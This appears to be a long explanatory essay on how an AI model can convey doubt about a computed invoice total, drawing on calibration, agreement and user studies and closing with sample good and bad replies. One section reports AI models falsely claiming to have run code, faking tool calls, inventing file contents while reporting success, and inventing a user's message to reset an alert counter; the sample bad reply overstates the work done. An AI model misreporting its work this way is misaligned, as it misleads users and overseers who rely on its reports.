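When an assistant gives a total, it can also say how far the user should trust it. Many products show the same short warning with every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes". This is true, but it doesn't help anyone tell a good total from a bad one. A warning changes the odds that an answer is right as follows:

odds after the warning = odds before × (share of right answers with the warning ÷ share of wrong answers with the warning)

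A warning is useful only if the assistant gives it selectively. If every answer carries one, the warning doesn't change the odds that an answer is right. Suppose instead that an assistant gets 90 of 100 totals right, and puts a warning on 9 of those 90 and on 6 of the 10 wrong ones. Then 60% of the totals with a warning are right, compared with 95% of those without.

### Four reasons to doubt a total

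It also helps to say what the doubt is about, because each kind has a different remedy:

| Source of doubt | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed files | Four scans are illegible | Better scans from the user |
| Misread values | The table has €4.10 instead of €4,100 | The original invoice |
| Unclear definition | "Spent" may or may not include tax | An answer from the user |
| Faulty calculation | A join counts one invoice twice | A row count or a second calculation |

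If the assistant only says "This may be inaccurate", the user doesn't know whether to look for a better scan, open an invoice or explain what they meant. The possible errors also affect the total differently. Missing invoices nearly always make it too low, while a misread value can make it too high or too low. Leaving out 20% tax changes the total by a fixed proportion, even if the assistant has read every file correctly.

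Doubts about definitions are the easiest to overlook, because nothing in the data looks wrong. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) describes a system that was asked how much water a government organization had used. It reported the weight of stored products that listed water as an ingredient, when it should have started from the records of what the organization had issued. Saying "I added up products in storage" would have revealed the mistake, but a general warning would not have.

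### Whether stated confidence predicts errors

The simplest way to measure doubt is to ask the model how sure it is. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it calls 80% certain turn out to be right. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, tested this with five older models on questions about Wikipedia tables:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Answers that were right | Separation of right from wrong |
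|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 76.2% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 69.3% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5% | 69.0% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 65.6% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 65.5% | 0.81 |

The last column is AUROC, the chance that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

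Good calibration alone doesn't reveal which answers are wrong. If GPT-4o had said "76%" every time, its confidence would have matched its accuracy, but the user still couldn't have told which quarter of the answers to distrust. Voss found that a statistical correction reduced Llama 3.3's average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 31 percentage points to 3 but left the separation at 0.52.

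Asking the model to reconsider can make its confidence a worse guide to whether the answer is correct. When Voss asked Gemini 2.5 Flash in a second step whether its answer was correct, the separation fell from 0.81 to 0.51. On a harder set of table questions, the separation was 0.42, so the model tended to be more confident in its wrong answers. One possible explanation, suggested by the title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), is that a model's confidence mostly reflects how firmly it has settled on an answer.

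### Agreement between repeated runs

The model can instead answer the question several times and check whether the results match. On the harder questions, the separation was 0.78 to 0.86 for methods of this kind and 0.42 to 0.76 for the models' own ratings. One of these methods uses the same table in four file formats. Answers were right more than 85% of the time when all four results agreed, but less than 40% of the time when fewer than three did. In *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2025), Venkat and Anjali also compared stated confidence with agreement, for database queries, and reported that agreement was the best of the methods that don't need access to the model's internal probabilities.

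Venkat and Anjali tested agreement with a newer model, GPT-5.1. It answered each question five times on two sets of database questions, Spider and the harder BIRD. They compared the first answer, which the user would see, with the results of all five runs:

| Runs with the same result as the answer shown | Spider: right | Spider: wrong | BIRD: right | BIRD: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 849 (95%) | 40 | 970 (90%) | 107 |
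| 3 | 27 (79%) | 7 | 95 (73%) | 35 |
| 2 or fewer | 34 (57%) | 26 | 110 (51%) | 107 |

When runs disagree, there is good reason to doubt the answer, since answers that matched at most one other run were wrong about half the time. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, because at least four runs agreed on 40 of the 73 wrong Spider answers and 107 of the 249 wrong BIRD answers. The exact shares are uncertain because another model judged which answers were right, and two versions of that judge differed by about ten percentage points on BIRD.

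Runs can agree on a wrong answer when the model makes the same mistake every time. Venkat and Anjali imagine a query that counts the sites in one state that hold a certain chemical. The true number is 213, but the query returns 2 on every run because the organization stopped filling in the location column years ago and now puts the state in each site's code.

A second model may not make the same mistakes as the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each Spider question once, and its result differed from GPT-5.1's on 28% of them. GPT-5.1 was right on 81% of those, compared with about 97% where the two models agreed. This check takes only one extra run, while five runs cost about five times as much as one. But a second model can't supply a definition that is missing from the files either.

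Newer models may also be better at rating themselves. When Venkat and Anjali asked GPT-5.1 to estimate the probability that each answer was right, the separation was 0.81 on Spider and 0.69 in the same BIRD run. Averaging this estimate with the level of agreement worked better than using agreement alone. But the model's probabilities were further from the truth on average than if every answer had been given the same probability, equal to the model's overall accuracy.

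A single score that combines every kind of doubt can be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Venkat and Anjali's company designed such a score for its own product, based on checks such as whether the tables existed and whether the data supported every claim in the reply. In the first BIRD test, answers with a score between 0.7 and 0.8 were right only 36.5% of the time, while the 534 answers with a score of exactly 0.59 were right 70.4% of the time. Many of those 534 had received the lower score because of an unsupported remark elsewhere in the reply, which is a fault but only weak evidence that the number is wrong.

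### How people respond to hedges

A reliable measure of doubt is useful only if it reaches the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right, based on its explanations. They compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities. For three older models, the internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.75 to 0.78, but people's estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations left out most of the useful information in the probabilities.

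In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence closely matched these phrases. People were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that adds three paragraphs about its method may therefore make a wrong total more convincing.

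The researchers then looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates were closer to the truth here and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, though, probably because most didn't know the subjects well enough to find a better answer. Someone with invoices can do more if the assistant names the doubtful file, because they can open it and check.

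The model's internal probabilities may be less useful when a program calculates the total, because they would mostly reflect whether the model copied the program's output correctly, not whether the program used the right invoices. In that case, the assistant should base a statement like "I am somewhat sure" on checks of the files and the calculation.

Expressing doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") tends to make people more cautious than an impersonal phrase ("It's unclear, but it seems...") does. It can also make them less willing to use the assistant, which is a drawback if its answers are usually right. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that experiments test such cues under controlled conditions, while real conversations mix many of them. A hedge may have less effect next to a neat table and a confident summary.

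More detailed warnings can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on single words or word pieces made people agree with the AI more often, but no better at finding its errors. Marking uncertain relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. Marking uncertainty about the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Highlighting a few doubtful invoices might similarly make people think that all the others have been verified, so the assistant should say whether they have.

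Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared a standard disclaimer with specific information about the risks of using AI for health questions. The 500 participants either saw only the disclaimer or read a series of cards about the risks, some of which also explained the causes of those risks. The cards lowered trust by about 0.45 standard deviations, and cards about health lowered it more than general ones. But overall, the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. People who knew more about AI felt more confident after reading the cards than after the disclaimer, while people who prefer not to think analytically felt less confident.

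Every group in that experiment saw some kind of warning, so the results can't show whether the standard disclaimer has any effect. They do show that making people more suspicious is different from helping them decide. A warning that "invoice totals from AI are often wrong" might lower a manager's trust in a correct total. If the assistant instead says "I couldn't read the March invoice from the printing firm," the manager knows which invoice to check.

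### What a sample check can show

An assistant can base its confidence on a check of the records. Suppose someone picks 50 of the 226 invoices in the total at random, compares each amount with the original document and finds no mistakes. If a share p of all the records were wrong, the chance of finding none in a sample of n would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible:

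p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50, p is about 5.8%. This is the exact version of the 3/n rule, which gives 6%. If the check does find mistakes, the limit rises quickly:

| Wrong records in the sample | Highest plausible error rate, sample of 50 | Sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 12.1% | 6.2% |

With 226 invoices, 5.8% is about 13. A more precise calculation, which accounts for the sample covering more than a fifth of the invoices, lowers this to 11. So even if the check finds no errors, as many as 11 amounts could plausibly be wrong.

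The result puts an upper limit on the number of wrong invoices, but not on the error in the total. Suppose the program's total for the 226 invoices is €9.2 million, but it recorded a €1 million invoice as €100,000. The true total is €10.1 million, which puts the department over its €10 million limit. A random sample of 50 has only a 22% chance of including that invoice, so the check will probably miss it. The assistant would therefore be wrong to tell the manager that the total is accurate to within 5.8%.

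Auditors often pick random euros from the total, here 50 out of €9.2 million, and check the invoices they belong to, which makes large invoices more likely to come up. If every invoice they check is right, they can be 95% confident that overstated amounts have inflated the total by no more than 5.8%, or about €535,000. This method works less well for amounts that are too low. The €1 million invoice is listed as only €100,000 in the table, so its chance of coming up is about 42%. Comparing it with the supplier's other invoices, or with the company's accounts, would be more likely to reveal the mistake.

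Neither kind of sample can detect a missing file, and even checking all 226 records wouldn't help, because the four illegible scans and any invoices the user forgot to upload aren't among them. The check can also pass when the definition is wrong, for example if all 50 amounts match the invoices but exclude tax when the user wanted it included. The assistant should report what the check covered: "I compared 50 of the 226 amounts with the invoices, and all 50 matched."

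By the same calculation, a developer would need 59 correct totals out of 59 on similar files to support the claim that an assistant gets at least 95% of totals right. Without such a test, "95% sure" is a guess that users could mistake for a measurement.

### Giving a range for unread files

If the assistant knows how many files it couldn't read, it can often calculate how much they might change the answer. Let S be the subtotal for the n records it could read, m the number of unread files, and a and b the lowest and highest amounts that any of them could plausibly contain. Assuming one record per file:

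| Question | Lowest answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many records meet a condition? (k found so far) | k | k + m |
| What is the total? | S + m × a | S + m × b |
| What is the average? | (S + m × a) ÷ (n + m) | (S + m × b) ÷ (n + m) |
| What is the largest amount? | Largest amount read so far | That amount or b, whichever is larger |

With the earlier limit of €50,000 per invoice, the department's four illegible scans could raise its €9.2 million subtotal to at most €9.4 million. But any of them could also be a credit note for up to €50,000, so the total could be as low as €9.0 million. The average is therefore between about €39,100 and €40,900, so the illegible scans hardly affect it. If the assistant can tell from the file names that all four are invoices, the lowest possible total rises to €9.2 million.

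The range for a count doesn't depend on any assumptions about amounts, but the range for a sum is reliable only if a and b are right. If one of the scans is a €700,000 invoice for building work, the true total could be far above €9.4 million. The assistant should state the assumption along with the range, since the user may know about the building work.

A range based on averages can be even more misleading. In the earlier example of the landlord's scans, the 200 legible invoices averaged €400. If the assistant assumes that the 40 missing ones are similar, it will estimate a total of €96,000. With a standard deviation of €300, the formula for a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus about €4,100. The true total is €280,000. The formula works only if files are missing at random, but these were missing because they all came from one supplier that sends scans.

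A range for missing files doesn't cover other doubts, such as whether the total includes tax. If the €9.2 million excludes 20% tax, the total with tax is about €11.0 million, far outside the range of €9.0 to €9.4 million. It is better to give one range without tax and another with it, because the manager will know which one applies. A single range covering both, €9.0 to €11.3 million, would be nearly useless if the manager's limit is €10 million.

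### When a hedge does more harm than good

If a program has counted the rows in a complete table, the result isn't an estimate, and "approximately 226 invoices" is less informative than "226 invoices". Needless hedges also make useful ones easier to ignore, because the user can't tell which are based on a real problem.

Hasson and colleagues include a strict version of this argument in the instructions for ScalableRAG, their system that keeps named sets of documents. When the agent counts documents, it must give a single whole number and never say "at least" or "approximately", because "hedging is always wrong". If it isn't sure that its search pattern has found the right documents, it must improve the pattern and count again. This prevents the agent from giving a vague answer instead of doing work it could still do.

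The rule makes sense for the counting step, but a count can be exact and still answer the wrong question. ScalableRAG's scores on the hotel questions show that its exact-looking answers were often wrong. The tests gave credit only for counts that matched the correct number exactly, so an agent could gain nothing by admitting doubt. But knowing about that doubt might have helped a user who acts on the count.

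The same instructions require the agent to state what is uncertain when its findings are partial. The two rules are compatible as long as the assistant states the count exactly and expresses doubt only about the files it couldn't read or the definition it had to assume. Even "at least" can be precise, as in this answer about the invoices: "I counted 226 invoices and credit notes dated 2025, without duplicates. Four more files are illegible, so the full number is at least 226 and at most 230."

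## Showing the work so that the user can check it

When an assistant reports only that it compared 50 of the 226 amounts in the table with the invoices and that all 50 matched, the user has to take its word for it. If it also lists the 50 files, with the amount in the table next to the amount on the invoice, the user can open a few of the invoices and repeat the comparison.

A fluent description may not match what the assistant did. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out that the supporting details in a chatbot's reply, which they call "explanations", give reasons why an answer is right but need not describe how the model arrived at it. When they watched 16 people use ChatGPT, nine took its explanations as more or less faithful descriptions of how it had worked. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly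 disagreed. In the invoice case, a model might write "I subtracted the credit notes" although its program added them, and the user could discover this only by checking the program or the rows it used.

### What a record has to contain

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, set out seven conditions that the record of a calculation should meet before anyone relies on the answer. Applied to the invoices, they look like this:

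| Condition | What it requires | How an invoice total could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The record includes every choice that affects the result | It doesn't include which date puts an invoice in 2025 |
| Executable | It contains a program or query that a computer can run | It contains only a paragraph about the method |
| Valid for the data | Every table and column in the query exists | The query uses a column called "net", but the table has only "amount" |
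| Faithful to the question | The operations are the ones the user asked for | The program averages the invoices instead of adding them |
| Replayable | The same data and software give the same result again | The program used that day's exchange rate and didn't save it |
| Consistent with the answer | The reply gives the number the program returned | The program returned €641,230.50 and the reply gives €614,230.50 |
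| Auditable | Someone else can inspect the calculation and its assumptions | The script disappears when the conversation ends |

A total can meet all seven conditions and still be wrong, because none of them requires the data to be complete. The record therefore also needs the list of files.

Dutta and Moharir also propose that the assistant write an "execution contract" before it writes the query. This is a short, structured statement of what it is about to calculate. Their example is a question about which region had the highest revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. The contract names the tables, the column that connects them, the filters, the grouping, the two parts of the ratio and the order of the steps. A program can then check whether the query really excludes trial accounts. A contract for the invoices might contain the following:

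- Records: one row for each invoice or credit note.
- Period: invoice date from January 1 to December 31, 2025.
- Amount: the amount due for that invoice, including value-added tax (VAT), without any balance carried over.
- Duplicates: count documents once if they have the same supplier, number, date and amount.
- Credit notes: subtract them.
- Currency: convert dollars at $1.13 per euro.
- Steps: select by date, remove duplicates, convert, then add.

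Dutta and Moharir recommend that by default an agent plan the calculation before it sees any values, because a model that has already seen a plausible result can invent a method to fit it. The agent should record the reason for any exception. Finding duplicates, for example, requires looking at the data, and an assistant working with invoices has to open a few to learn that some are in dollars. A workable rule would be to write the plan after looking at the layout but before calculating any total, and to note every later change. Dutta and Moharir didn't test whether planning without seeing the values helps.

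A contract is also easier to read than a program. Someone who can't read Python can still see that the assistant plans to include VAT, and can object before it processes 240 files.

### Right answers from wrong calculations

A wrong calculation can produce the right number by luck. If the assistant's program for totaling 2025 invoices doesn't filter by year, the total is still correct when every file is from 2025. But if the user adds the January 2026 invoices and asks for the 2025 total again, the same program gives a total that is too high.

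Dutta and Moharir measure how often this happens with a simple ratio:

share = right answers whose calculation fails the check ÷ all right answers

In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote queries for 100 database questions from BIRD Mini-Dev. It wrote the query directly, after a summary in words, or after a contract. A program then compared each query with a reference query and looked for problems such as missing filters and wrong joins.

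| What the model wrote | Right answers | Failed the check | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 20 | 11 | 55.0% | 31.5–76.9% |
| Summary, then query | 22 | 13 | 59.1% | 36.4–79.3% |
| Contract, then query | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 25.6–67.2% |

The contract has the lowest share, but each share is based on only 20 to 24 right answers, and the intervals overlap too much to rank the three prompts.

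The check can also reject a sound query because it is written differently from the reference, so the shares combine wrong calculations with ones the program couldn't verify. Queries that passed the check were about as likely to give the right answer as those that failed. Across the three prompts, 249 queries ran, and the right answer came from 31 of the 122 that passed (25%) and 35 of the 127 that failed (28%). Dutta and Moharir note that a valid calculation can miss the reference answer when a question is ambiguous or has several defensible answers, but their figures are still a poor guide to how often right answers come from faulty calculations.

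When the model first wrote a summary in words, 83 of its queries ran, but only 67 agreed with both the summary and the answer. When it wrote a contract first, both figures were 82. The paper still mentions contract-first queries that lacked filters or otherwise departed from the contract, so a program should compare each query with its contract.

### Pointing to the exact place in a document

A useful record also shows where each amount came from. A user can check a figure in seconds from an entry such as "invoice 117, page 2, Amount due: €1,200.00". The RADAR runtime, which Yan and colleagues built to check an agent's steps, records the file and the position within it, such as the sheet of a workbook. When it repairs a database query, it saves both the original and the repaired version.

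Models are much less reliable when they have to point to the evidence themselves. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti et al., 2026) tested 16 models on questions about single pages from reports, scientific papers and slides, and required them to mark the paragraph, table or picture that supported each answer. Larger models generally answered better, but without special training, even those with more than 30 billion parameters rarely scored above 35% for marking the right place, and the smallest models often scored below 10%. Training on the benchmark's examples raised the scores of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by more than 20 points, which put them ahead of larger models without that training. The best current models are much larger than any of these and may do better.

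To build an answer key for 296,000 questions, the researchers used a model and covered one part of the page at a time. They measured the model's perplexity, which is high when the model finds the known answer surprising:

score of a part = log(perplexity with the part covered) − log(perplexity with the whole page visible)

If covering the line "Amount due: €1,200.00" makes "€1,200.00" much harder to predict, that line is probably the evidence. De Grandis and colleagues discarded questions where no part clearly stood out. In some of the source collections, human reviewers found that more than 95% of the marked places were right.

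Every question in the benchmark has a single piece of evidence on one page, but the yearly total depends on more than 200 amounts. Recording each amount's location during extraction is therefore safer than asking the model for the locations afterwards. The extraction step can return each amount with its page number and the words printed next to it. A program then searches the page for those words and flags the row if they aren't there. This check catches invented amounts but not real amounts taken from the wrong line.

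### Whether explanations and sources help people catch errors

For their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each participant saw one prepared reply per question from an invented assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Some replies contained only the answer. Others added an explanation, links to three sources, or both. These are the shares of people whose final answer was right:

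| Theta's reply | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. They also made people feel there was nothing more to ask. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation, 65.3% said they would probably ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% when it added an explanation. Sources worked better because they raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

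The best combination depends on how accurate the assistant is. Adding an explanation to sources gained 6.5 points when Theta was right and lost 8.7 when it was wrong. By these figures, the explanation helps overall if the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time, provided both kinds of mistake are equally serious, which they aren't for a department close to its spending limit.

In the main online experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, and people opened a source for only about a quarter of the replies that had any. In the earlier study, where researchers were watching, the rate was 63.8%. Someone working alone on an expense report probably behaves more like the online participants.

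When Theta was wrong, checking its sources helped, but most people who did so still got the answer wrong. Those who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who ignored the links. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but the links led to whole web pages. Links to the exact line might have worked better.

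Visible contradictions also made people more careful. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People still accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictions, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so some of the gap may come from differences between the questions.

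The experiment used factual questions with two possible answers, and the participants knew little about the subjects. People know more about their own invoices, so they can do more with a breakdown of the total than these participants could do with a web link. Law and colleagues also found that people doubted wrong statements more when they could see the program code. But most people won't open an attachment, so the reply itself has to include anything that could change a decision.

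### Claims of work that never happened

A model can also describe work that it didn't do. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for running code. In some conversations, it claimed to have used a laptop.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's test results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often models avoided making things up when a prompt required a tool they didn't have or referred to a missing attachment. When the tool was missing, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided making anything up only 26.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for Mythos Preview. When an attachment or other context was missing, Mythos Preview's rate was 93.8%. According to the summary, earlier models often wrote out fake tool calls with fake results, as if they had really queried a database. A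 user would have trouble telling such text from a genuine record.

Agents that work with files can also make them up. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that, when its download tool doesn't work, invents the file's contents, saves the file and reports success. If an agent did this for one of the 240 invoices after failing to download it from a supplier's website, the list of files would still look complete.

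Newer models do this less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 measures how often a model's final report contradicted what it had done during training tasks. On the tasks shared by all the compared models, the rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The classifier used to detect contradictions was built to flag only clear cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

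Such rates depend heavily on the test. In the same comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 misreported its work in 0.46% of tasks. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, 65.2% of the same model's summaries of its coding work were dishonest in another Anthropic test, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. Neither test measures how often an assistant will misreport an invoice total, but the improvement was large in both.

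Even a rare false claim can spoil a count. While monitoring its own use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which the model had to track how many alerts in a row had gone without a human response. The model claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Someone who looked only at the counter would have seen an ordinary number. Anthropic saw erratic behaviour of this sort in less than 0.001% of the model's responses.

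The best protection is a record that the model didn't write. Some products show the code that ran and its output separately from the reply, and a user can also rerun a saved script. If neither is possible, the user can pick a few rows from the assistant's table and open those invoices. The user should choose the rows, because the assistant might offer only correct examples. If half of the amounts were invented, three random checks would find at least one invented amount seven times out of eight.

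### A complete reply to the invoice question

Suppose 12 of the 240 files are illegible scans this time, and the user has asked for dollars to be converted at $1.13 per euro. A good reply might read:

> The invoices I could read come to **€641,230.50** for 2025. This total is incomplete because 12 of your 240 files are scans I couldn't read.
>
> I took "spent" to mean all invoices dated in 2025, paid or unpaid, including VAT and minus credit notes. Without VAT, the figure is €552,830.30.
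>
> | | Documents | Amount |
> |---|---|---|
> | Invoices in euros | 203 | €612,480.50 |
> | Invoices in dollars ($33,900.00) | 12 | €30,000.00 |
> | Credit note | 1 | −€1,250.00 |
> | Total so far | 216 | €641,230.50 |
>
> Of the 228 files I read, I left out nine dated 2024 or 2026 and three second copies of invoices I had already counted.
>
> The files I couldn't read are scan_01.pdf to scan_12.pdf. I found 11 monthly invoices for €8,000 from your landlord but none for August, so the August invoice may be one of these scans. Could you send clearer scans, or fill in those 12 rows in the attached spreadsheet?
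>
> The spreadsheet, invoices_2025.xlsx, lists all 240 files. For each one I read, it gives the amount, the page and the words printed next to the amount. After any correction, you can run the script total_2025.py to recalculate the total from the spreadsheet.

The first two sentences give the number and the main reason not to treat it as final, so a user who stops there won't mistake a subtotal for the full amount. The documents add up to 216, and 216 + 9 + 3 + 12 = 240, which anyone can check without opening an attachment. The remark about the landlord lets the user apply knowledge the assistant lacks, such as whether August was rent-free.

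The script could be as short as this:

```python
import pandas as pd

files = pd.read_excel("invoices_2025.xlsx")
assert len(files) == 240 and files["file"].is_unique

read = files[files["status"] == "read"]
key = ["supplier", "number", "type"]
needed = key + ["date", "currency", "amount"]
assert read[needed].notna().all().all()

counted = read[read["date"].dt.year == 2025].drop_duplicates(needed)
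assert not counted.duplicated(key).any()

rate = {"EUR": 1, "USD": 1 / 1.13}
sign = {"invoice": 1, "credit note": -1}
euros = (counted["amount"].abs()
         * counted["currency"].map(rate)
         * counted["type"].map(sign))
assert euros.notna().all()

label = "Total" if len(read) == len(files) else "Total so far"
print(label, round(euros.sum(), 2), "from", len(counted), "documents")
```

Each line that starts with "assert" stops the program if a check fails, for example if a file is missing from the list or two copies of an invoice show different amounts. The program prints "Total so far" until every file has the status "read". It starts from the spreadsheet instead of the PDFs because a model might extract slightly different values on a second reading.

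### The same number in a bad reply

An assistant could do the same work, get the same result and write this:

> After a thorough analysis of all 240 invoices, I found that your company spent approximately €641,000 in 2025. I carefully reviewed each document, converted foreign currencies, removed duplicates and double-checked the calculations to ensure accuracy. Please note that AI can make mistakes, so you may wish to verify important figures.

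The words "all 240 invoices" are the most harmful, because the assistant read only 228 and a user who doesn't know this has no reason to look for better scans. If the company's limit for the year is €650,000, the user will think almost €9,000 is left. The landlord's August invoice alone would use up €8,000 of that, and 11 other files are unread.

Adding "approximately" makes the answer more misleading, because it suggests that the true figure could be slightly higher or lower, when the missing invoices will almost certainly make it higher. Rounding also makes the figure harder to check against the company's accounts, where a difference of exactly €8,000 would suggest that the landlord's invoices are missing.

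The bad reply doesn't define "spent". If the budget excludes VAT, the user will compare it with a figure that is €88,400.20 too high. The good reply gives the figure without VAT in its second paragraph.

The second sentence is the kind of explanation that made people in Kim and colleagues' experiment more willing to accept wrong answers. Nobody can check "carefully reviewed", and "double-checked" may describe something that never happened. "Removed duplicates" is true here, but the user can't see which files the assistant removed. If it had merged two separate €49 invoices from the hosting company, the user could find the mistake in the spreadsheet but not from this sentence.

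The warning at the end would fit any answer, and it leaves the user to verify 240 files with no indication of where to start. In the good reply, the assistant asks for 12 scans by name. Once the user sends them, the assistant can fill in those 12 rows of the spreadsheet, run the same script and report the full total.
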